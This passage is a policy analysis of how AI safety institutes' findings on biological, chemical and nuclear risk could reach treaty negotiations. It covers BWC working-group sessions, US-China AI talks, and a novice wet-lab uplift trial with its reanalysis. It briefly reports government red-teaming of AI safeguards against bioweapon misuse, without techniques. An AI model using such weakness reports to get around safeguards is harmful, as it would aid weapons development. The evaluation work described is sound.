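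This design has led to several disputes, including one over how reports should handle disagreement among scientists. At the February 2026 session, some delegations wanted consensus reports, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Many of them would accept a report that set out opposing views side by side, and others feared that tight rules would hamper the experts. A consensus requirement would let one government's expert block a finding that the government disliked. At a UNIDIR event in August, members of existing advisory bodies said that recording dissent openly was often more useful. But a report that only records disagreement lets each government pick the view it prefers, as with the four separate annexes of 1959.

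Delegations have also disagreed about how quickly a temporary working group could be created. In February some wanted only the review conference, which meets every five years, to have that power, and others said this would be far too slow. The draft also allowed the mechanism's chair to propose a group that would go ahead unless a member objected, but delegates had not settled who would pay for it. By August they had agreed that such groups "may be established for a specific time". They had also agreed that the Review Group would report to members every year and that the review conference would receive a compilation of the five years' reports.

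Niger proposed that the selection of experts reflect equitable geographical representation. Many delegations supported this, and only the United States declined to join a consensus. Delegates also discussed the experts' independence, but did not settle what would happen if an expert hid a conflict of interest or whether the nominating government should share the blame. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has served on advisory committees, thinks the risk to an expert's reputation and future funding makes people take declarations of interest seriously.

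A larger problem is that many governments treat the scientific mechanism as part of a bargain that also includes a mechanism for international cooperation. The cooperation mechanism mostly interests countries that want easier access to biological technology. In August, delegates rearranged paragraphs so that the texts on the two mechanisms would match. A dispute about who may contribute to the cooperation fund can therefore delay scientific advice.

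### What the 2026 sessions achieved

The group missed its deadline of the end of 2025 and added a session in February 2026. At the August session, delegations that had accepted passages in informal talks refused to confirm them in the formal meeting, and Meyer sent everyone home early on the first afternoon. The pace improved once he moved the hardest subjects to small groups. Pakistan led the small group on science, which settled the reporting schedule on Wednesday and the make-up of the Reporting Committee on Friday. Some delegations had only one person in the building and could not follow all the groups at once.

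When the session closed on 21 August, delegations had accepted about 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally. This figure overstates the progress because all the agreement is provisional, and a government that rejects the final package is not bound by paragraphs it accepted earlier. Meyer had also set aside some of the most difficult questions, including when the new bodies would need consensus and how much authority the annual meetings would have over them. If the review conference failed to agree on something the advisory body needed, and the annual meeting could not step in, the body might have to wait five years for a decision.

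Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in earlier sessions, and a week before the August meeting their ministers announced closer cooperation on the convention. But the United States also held up text on outside donors and the choice of experts. CBW Events quotes the departing Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warning that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement in December.

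The group has one more session, on 7–11 December 2026, and the review conference follows in 2027. Meyer wants some decisions to take effect at that conference, because a process that only starts there might not produce anything until the next one, in 2032. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a UNIDIR article published on 25 November, Khotcholava (2026) argued that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel. The advisory mechanism was still only a draft at that point.

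### The American proposal to use AI for verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention and would pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. This was surprising because the United States had rejected verification in 2001. Under Secretary DiNanno led the American delegation to the annual meeting that December. In August, the first name on the American list had been that of a deputy assistant secretary.

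The proposal has had little visible effect on the drafting. The Working Group expects the 2027 conference to create another group to discuss compliance and verification, and that group's remit includes methods and techniques, so an AI system could fit there. In February the United States asked for those discussions to cover only Articles I and II, the ban on biological weapons and the duty to destroy them. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the Americans questioned wording about legally binding measures. The daily reports on the August session don't mention the AI system. They are selective and leave out what delegates said behind closed doors, but they would probably have mentioned a formal American design. As of late November 2026, the United States had not delivered the system that DiNanno promised senators.

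It is also unclear what such a system would analyse. Of the VEREX measures, AI seems best suited to those that work from a distance, such as reading publications, comparing trade records and sorting satellite images. It could do these faster and on a larger scale than the analysts of 1993. But it would have the same difficulty telling banned work from permitted work, and a false alarm about a vaccine plant could become an international accusation. Other governments would also want to see the data and check the method, as the seismologists could in 1984. The United States might have to share intelligence it would rather keep secret, or ask others to trust a conclusion they could not test.

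Researchers in Hamburg are working on a narrower use of AI. UNIDIR reports that their VERIBIO project uses a model to recognise when the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process differs from the expected one, which could mean that someone has swapped in a strain that produces a harmful agent. The project is at an early stage and aims to protect companies' confidential details. Even if it works, the measurements would have to come from inside the plant, so governments would again have to agree on who may go in.

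## 2023–2026: how AI safety institutes' findings travel now

Several delegations to the biological weapons meetings include scientists from defence laboratories, but nobody from an AI safety institute appears on the 2025 participant lists. The institutes' findings on chemical, biological and nuclear risks mostly go to other readers, only some of whom have colleagues in a treaty forum.

### To the developer

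The company that made a model usually gets the most detailed account of the model's faults. In May 2025 the British institute began trying to defeat the safeguards against people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of those safeguards and versions of its models that refused fewer requests. In September OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Its engineers fixed some of the weaknesses in software and used others to retrain the filters that screen conversations.

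This route is quick and visibly changes the product. But engineers want to know which trick got past a filter, and that is less useful to negotiators, who want to know how much the model would help someone who got past it.

The developers have also come closer to the treaty meetings than the institutes have. Anthropic received findings from the British and American institutes in 2024, and its head of global affairs attended the December 2025 meeting on biological weapons with a non-governmental organisation. That doesn't show anyone discussed test results there, and a company would choose which results to mention.

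### To security agencies

In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The task force's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological risks. The science adviser on the American biological weapons delegation in 2025 came from the Energy Department, so a finding could have reached him through his own department. The British institute has a similar path through its partnership with Dstl, which sends biologists to the same meetings. These are probably the shortest routes to a treaty forum, but they are also the hardest to trace because agencies rarely publish what they tell each other about weapons.

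Much of the American work on nuclear risk began outside the institute. In 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, test its models. In August 2025 the company announced that the two had built a filter to separate dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, such as a student's homework questions. It correctly sorted about 96 per cent of a set of invented conversations. The agency had supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic could not have written alone because American law restricts information about warhead design to people with clearance.

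A nuclear finding therefore starts in the organisation whose scientists advised on the test-ban treaties, and it would reach interagency clearance more easily than a biological finding from the Commerce Department. However, the filter provides little evidence of uplift, because it measures whether software recognises a dangerous question. A delegation would also need to know whether the answer would have helped the person asking.

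### To ministers

In May 2024, just before an AI summit in Seoul, the British institute published results for five models. It had asked them more than 600 chemistry and biology questions written by specialists, and several models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The questions tested knowledge, and someone who can answer them may still be unable to make anything in a laboratory.

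On 22 May the European Union and ministers from 27 countries, including Britain and the United States but not China, signed a statement on severe AI risks. The risks included models that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and the statement stressed the need to act consistently with both weapons conventions. The timing doesn't prove that the test results shaped the text, since officials had discussed the same danger at the first AI summit in November 2023. Most of the signatories were responsible for technology, and they assigned no tasks to the treaty bodies.

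### To the public

The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 contained a finding that a delegation to biological weapons talks could use. Non-experts with access to an AI model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from genetic material. The finding covers only the written plan, and a novice could still fail in the lab. Delegates met in Geneva that month and could have read the report, but their instructions would not have changed unless someone in a capital had read it first.

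In January 2025 the US institute published a revised draft of its guidance for developers on preventing misuse, and the OPCW's working group on AI later cited the draft. This is the clearest case of an institute's document entering the work of a treaty body. The American centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to AP, which makes a second case less likely.

### What the institutes hold back

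The British institute identified the five models in its May 2024 results only by colour. Companies might stop volunteering their models if the institute embarrassed them. It also kept its test questions private. Developers could otherwise train a model to pass, and a list of the weapons questions that a model answers well would help people trying to build weapons.

These are good reasons for secrecy, but secrecy weakens a finding in negotiations. A delegation that submitted the result in a working paper would be asking others to accept a score without seeing the questions or knowing which model was tested. In 1984 the Soviet Union and the United States could each check the other's seismic readings, but a foreign government can check an AI finding only by running its own tests on the model, perhaps without the access the British institute had.

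### Tests by several institutes

The institutes have sometimes tested the same model. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, having given the company their findings before it released the model. Both looked at biology, but their results are easiest to compare on hacking tasks. The model solved 32.5 per cent of the 40 published challenges the Americans used, against 35 per cent for the best older model they tested. The British used a different set, in which it solved 36 per cent of the apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, against 29 per cent for the best older model.

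So one institute found the new model slightly behind and the other found it ahead. The American gap was one task out of 40, which is no real difference. A diplomat who saw only one result could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco that month. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not belong. The members have since dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, as the British and Americans did with their own institutes. Its first three joint exercises were these:

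| Published | Who took part | What they tested | Where results differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore, United States | A Meta model, on general knowledge, invented answers and several languages | Small differences in how each team set up the test could change the score |
| June 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Two models in ten languages, on harms such as violent crime and breaches of privacy | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and automatic graders sometimes disagreed with human ones |
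| July 2025 | The same nine | AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, on leaks of data, fraud and hacking | Settings such as the number of attempts changed the results |

The first exercise resembled the Finnish round robins. None of the three exercises covered chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Governments that share such knowledge with only a few allies would find it hard to write a common weapons test with nine partners, and translating the questions into ten languages would spread them further. Like the seismologists who practised on earthquakes, the institutes have practised joint testing on the subjects where secrecy matters least.

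### Two bodies that summarise the science

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and the British institute provides the secretariat. Some 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD named advisers to it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

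Both editions discuss chemical and biological weapons. According to the second, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The experts summarise published evidence and recommend no policies, which probably makes the text easier for governments with different views to accept. Because the evidence must be published, the text cannot include secret findings. The experts write for the AI summits, and no weapons treaty requires its members to receive or discuss the report.

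The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and write one summary report a year. The assembly approved their appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the panel's first report informed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva that summer.

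The assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. That might include a terrorist's use of a chatbot, but it would not include a government's weapons programme or an autonomous weapon. The panel reports to a meeting in the same city as the biological weapons talks, but its mandate excludes most of what those talks cover.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* similarly says that the Americans treated the earlier talks as a matter of national security and technology, while the Chinese treated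 them more as a way to steady relations.

In September 2026 the United States and China restarted their AI dialogue under different leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the two countries' trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said the new dialogue came out of trade consultations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September and would operate under the same mechanism.

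China and the United States count the meetings of their AI dialogue differently. The Chinese ministry said that Bessent and He had already held the first session, where they exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) accordingly called the November meeting the "next round". American officials called it the inaugural meeting, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said that the two teams were still settling the agenda and participants.

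Little is public about who assists the two leaders. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported before the first session that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might attend. One of Chen's sources said Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had been sounding out the Chinese on American proposals. The State Department provides most of the American biological weapons delegation. It led the 2024 talks jointly with the National Security Council but does not lead the current ones.

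Bessent has mentioned one subject that a weapons treaty covers, the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. He said later talks could address it, along with AI agents that nobody can control. On 10 November he added that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The institutes do this work, so their staff would be the obvious people to prepare the exchange. But their methods would then reach a Treasury-led team and one other government, and the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention would learn only what those two chose to tell them.

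The more definite plan is a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States proposed it for incidents that affect national security and kept export controls off the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster then said the governments would first have to agree on a definition of a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens when one side fails to report (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*). The experts who went to Geneva in 1958 arrived without a comparable threshold.

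Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a US-China AI incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. He also thought it would need technical staff, who might work in the existing safety institutions or in new regulators (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Placing them in the safety institutes would give the institutes a permanent diplomatic role, but this is one analyst's suggestion. He added that the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information, and each side will hesitate to describe a failure that might reveal what its best models can do.

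The political signals have been erratic. On 29 September, days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi. On 19 November the two leaders met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without details or a date (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

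### The conventional weapons conference

While Trump was in Asia, governments were discussing military AI under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have argued for more than a decade about adding rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that such weapons need not use AI, though AI can make their behaviour harder to predict or explain.

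The convention's seventh review conference opened in Geneva in mid-November 2026. A group of governmental experts had agreed on possible elements of a new instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. In a UN committee vote the month before, more than 160 states had called for talks. The United States, Russia and Israel signalled opposition to binding rules, and the United States suggested spending five years writing voluntary guidelines (WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*). The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could have stopped the proposal.

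The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The governmental experts have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how members were applying existing rules. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the biological weapons Working Group, told AP that diplomats "are very slow" (AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

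Neither AP nor WGCU mentioned an AI safety institute in its report on the conference. The Red Cross, which took a leading part in the debate, wants governments to ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and somebody would have to decide how to measure predictability. The institutes have relevant experience from studying how models behave when given difficult tasks and few restrictions. But most of their published work is on general-purpose models, and a targeting system's reliability depends on its sensors, its data and where soldiers use it. Defence ministries control those systems, so an institute would need their permission to test one if it were to have findings for the experts by 2028.

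## Testing each arrangement on an AI finding

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. The trial ended in August 2025, and the researchers published it the following February. The trial is a good test of the older arrangements because its results are uncertain and its AI models are already out of date. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that AI safety institutes could run such trials. The comparison here assumes that an institute produced this result and wanted a delegation to the Biological Weapons Convention to use it.

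### What the researchers found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, where they worked alone towards stated goals without written procedures. Their tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself.

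The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
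|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row compares four successes with five. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the other group's.

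Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely, so the range runs from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to well over double the chance.

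These results apply to models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offered in mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. The researchers warn that these may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### Two delegations, one trial

A delegation whose government opposes new measures on AI could accurately tell the meeting that novices with AI did no better than novices without it. It could add, also accurately, that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and that people in the AI group thought less of the models' help in week eight than in week two.

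A delegation that wanted action could quote the same paper's estimate of 1.42 and point out that the AI group did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a modest gain in those skills might matter. The delegation could also correctly cite *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

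The first delegation would be treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there was none. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the internet group's completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12.

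The second delegation would also be overreaching, because the range around 1.42 includes no effect. The same model's estimated uplift for the core sequence was only 1.32, so a delegate would be wrong to multiply together three factors of 1.42, one for each of the three core tasks, and announce almost threefold uplift. The tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues were done on a computer, so participants didn't have to keep cells alive.

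Neither delegation could infer the danger directly from the uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift.

A fair summary would be that mid-2025 models, with their filters off, gave novices no large advantage in finishing the work, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their chances. If an official left out the caveat about the trial's size, the result would sound more reassuring than it is.

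### What the transcripts added

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the AI models. The paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), concentrated on the task of assembling DNA. By the original count, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials and 56 had requested the right ones, but only 12 produced the right DNA. That suggested most had failed because they lacked practical skill.

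But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, and only some of these were right. The laboratory notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the practical step was 12 out of 29 (41 per cent) rather than 12 out of 56 (21 per cent). Bad advice from the AI models was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope much better with poorly written questions.

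If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have assembled the DNA. That is 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the internet group. This rough estimate could be too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better with their hands. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

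The analysis weakens the first delegation's case more than it strengthens the second's. The trial is no longer good evidence that the need for practical skill alone will keep novices from succeeding. But Rodriguez and colleagues did not measure how much 2026 models help people in a laboratory, and no published trial seems to have done so. A treaty document that included the February result would now need a correction.

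### Six routes, six tests

Each of the six routes has to pass the same tests. Access means the finding reaches the delegation with its conditions attached. Independence means the people who carry it have no strong interest in one reading. The route must also protect secrets and win the trust of governments that did not produce the finding. Speed is how quickly a result reaches the delegates. Correction is the power to update a result without the consent of someone who prefers the old one.

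The ratings are judgements about a finding like this one, under the conditions of late 2026:

| Route | Access | Independence | Secrets | Trust | Speed | Correction | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated agency | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Pressing a technical case inside one government |
| Institute staff as technical advisers | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Explaining a result to one delegation |
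| Defence science laboratory as go-between | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | Reaching the next meeting |
| Published methods tabled by a foreign ministry | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Letting other governments check a result soon |
| Expert group running joint trials | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Producing evidence that several governments accept |
| Treaty's advisory board | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Weighing conflicting studies |

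The routes differ little in independence, since governments choose or employ most of the people involved. They differ much more in how well they can handle secret results and how much other governments trust their advice, and a route that is better at one tends to be worse at the other. A scientist with access to secret results can advise one delegation freely, but other governments have little reason to believe that delegation.

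### Advising one government

A new agency modelled on the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency would have biologists who could read the paper and a director with a legal right to take disagreements to the president. Goodby and Koplow say the Biological Weapons Convention would not have been possible without the old agency, though Goodby worked there. But the director would probably decide which reading of the paper the government adopted. A director sceptical of arms control could stress the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent as easily as an enthusiast could stress the 1.42. An American agency would also need a new law, which makes it by far the slowest way to deliver findings from a trial that is already ageing. For this purpose, its weak independence and slow start outweigh its good access, though a government might want such an agency for other reasons.

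Sending institute staff as technical advisers needs only a foreign ministry's agreement and a seat on the delegation. If another delegate quoted the 1.42, the adviser could explain within minutes what it measured and that the filters had been off. The adviser would also know about the transcript analysis as soon as it appeared. But the adviser speaks only when the head of delegation allows it, and the institute depends on companies for access to their models. An institute might soften a finding to keep that access, although nothing in this trial would have embarrassed a particular company.

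A defence science laboratory has the opposite strengths. Dstl's biologists already attend the meetings and could hear about results through its partnership with the AI Security Institute. They would understand better than most AI specialists what growing cells or assembling DNA shows about a novice's abilities. Weapons laboratories have also started to run such studies themselves. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos in which staff with no biology experience used either AI and the internet or the internet alone.

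The choice is close, but a Dstl biologist with a written briefing from the institute would probably be better for the Working Group's December session. Dstl has a seat at the meeting, and no AI institute has had one so far. However, a condition on the finding is more likely to get lost when it passes through another organisation, because a biologist may not think to ask which version of a model the researchers used. Dstl would also have to wait for the institute to tell it about a correction. After the December session, the foreign ministry should add someone from the institute, so that each adviser can make up for what the other lacks.

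### Convincing other governments

Neither adviser would do much to convince a delegation that distrusted Britain or the United States. To persuade such a delegation, a foreign ministry could submit the trial's methods and results as a working paper, as Finland did with its handbooks on detecting chemical weapons. Hong and colleagues have published their methods in detail, and many universities have suitable laboratories.

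Other governments would still have grounds to question the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and finding no significant uplift suited the Forum's members. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also lowered the threshold for success in producing the virus after the trial ended, but they did so before learning who was in which group. That makes it much harder to accuse them of choosing the threshold to get a particular result. In 1959, by contrast, the Soviet scientists chose which seismic stations to leave out after seeing the readings. A delegation could defend the change of threshold only if the working paper explained the blinding.

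The trial would be difficult to repeat exactly. Outsiders could follow the biology, but they could not easily get the same models with their filters off, and developers may withdraw old versions. The trial could include an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, as a fixed reference, much as seismologists use explosions of known size to calibrate their instruments.

Published work is easier to correct. Rodriguez and colleagues had the trial's records and published their analysis less than nine months after the original paper. Any state could submit a new working paper citing their analysis and would not need anyone else's agreement.

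An expert group would go further by having several countries run the same trial with procedures they had agreed in advance. This would build trust, and it could also solve the problem of the original trial's small size. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent would require around 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Four countries that each repeated the trial at its original size would together come close to that number. The original cost $1.9 million, according to METR, so four would cost about $8 million without any savings.

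The first big seismic trial, however, came eight years after governments set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The AI institutes could give an expert group the procedures from their joint tests, but recruiting experts from countries outside the institutes' network would take longer. If revising a result required the group's consensus, an expert could be stuck with an old one. The group would also need to run its trials with harmless organisms and share all the data, which rules out the most sensitive questions.

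An advisory board would be better at weighing studies than at producing them. An institute's scientist could serve on it as an individual. The board could explain to delegates why the laboratory trial and the computer-based study gave such different answers. The forecasting study gives some reason to think this would help, because the forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. But diplomats might be slower to change their positions, because they have instructions from their capitals.

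Tabled methods are a better route than a board for this trial, though this choice is also close. A board is more independent, and governments would probably trust its summary more than a paper from one state. But the biological weapons board does not exist yet, and the chemical weapons board's AI group took over a year from its first meetings to its report. The working paper would also give a future board something to review. Over ten years, an expert group would be more useful than either, if governments set it up before they urgently needed its results.

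### Models change faster than meetings

When the November conference on autonomous weapons ended, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The trial supports his claim, since four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. By the December session, more than 15 months will have passed since the participants left.

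An old result can be too high or too low for current models. Newer models give better advice, but many now have extra safeguards, whereas the trial's models had their filters turned off. So a delegate could not simply raise the 1.42 to allow for progress.

The METR author proposes running a large trial about every six months and checking each new model with quicker tests in between. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy. The main constraint is staff, since the first trial took a team of four more than a year. The author acknowledges that the plan relies on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result. They cannot do that for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

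Treaty bodies could adapt by agreeing on a method instead of a number, much as the seismologists kept their basic design while replacing most of its parts. For AI, governments could agree on how to recruit novices, what tasks to set and how to count success, then attach an expiry date to every result. A delegation that cited the 2025 trial in 2027 would have to acknowledge that the result had expired.

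### Companies own the models

The governments in the test-ban talks owned the bombs, but the companies that own leading AI models are not parties to any treaty, and they decide who may test the models without filters. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows how much governments depend on these companies. According to *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a government text reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million on top of the government's £100 million. Most of the companies' contribution is computing and credits for their models, and they will also give access to some of their most capable ones. The lab will be an independent nonprofit, but its staff would find it awkward to publish a damaging finding about a company that supplies its tools. Bloomberg's account in Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes Britain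 as trying to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring AI.

Treaties can provide for checks on private companies. Chemical weapons inspectors regularly visit company-owned factories because governments agreed to admit them and then passed laws binding their own industries. AI developers have no equivalent duty, so an institute has access only as long as the developer, and sometimes the developer's government, allows it. A law requiring access would improve all six routes more than any change in how findings are passed on afterwards.

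### A detailed finding may help an attacker

This trial is an easy case. The virus was harmless, and because participants could switch between three companies' models, the results do not show a would-be attacker which model to use. An advisory board that included specialists in virology and national security assessed the risks before authorising publication.

A similar study of a dangerous pathogen would be harder to share. Transcripts showing where the models gave bad advice would help a delegate understand the result, but an attacker could also learn from them which steps to double-check. An institute could publish the design, the number of participants and the overall success rates while keeping the transcripts and exact tasks secret. But the published totals did not reveal the miscounted step, which Rodriguez and colleagues found in the notebooks and transcripts.

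Governments could borrow from managed access in chemical weapons inspections by letting visiting scientists choose a few transcripts at random and read them under supervision, without taking copies. This would be slow, and a host might still refuse to admit experts from a rival country. For the most sensitive findings, scientists' only practical route is likely to remain advising their own country's delegation.

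### No treaty limits AI capabilities

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI to create biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". He has a point about the analogy with arms control. Seismologists helped governments decide whether other governments could cheat, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what an untrained private person might do. A high figure would not mean that any state had violated its commitments.

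However, a finding can be useful without a treaty on AI. The Biological Weapons Convention already requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making such weapons, and a government cannot do that well if it doesn't know how much easier AI has made it to produce them. Members are also still negotiating a body to review new science. An AI finding could inform both efforts without anyone agreeing to limit a model. Scientific advisers have worked without treaty talks under way before, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for most of its existence.

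A finding that no rule refers to is still easy to ignore, and the two delegations would have no agreed way to decide whether 1.42 is a large effect. The METR author advises companies to think in advance about which results should make them deploy stronger safeguards, and gives a rise of 15 percentage points in novices' success as an example of a larger effect. Treaty members could agree, for instance, that their experts would meet within a few months if a repeat trial found such a result. This would be easier to negotiate before the next trial, because afterwards each government would know which threshold suited it.
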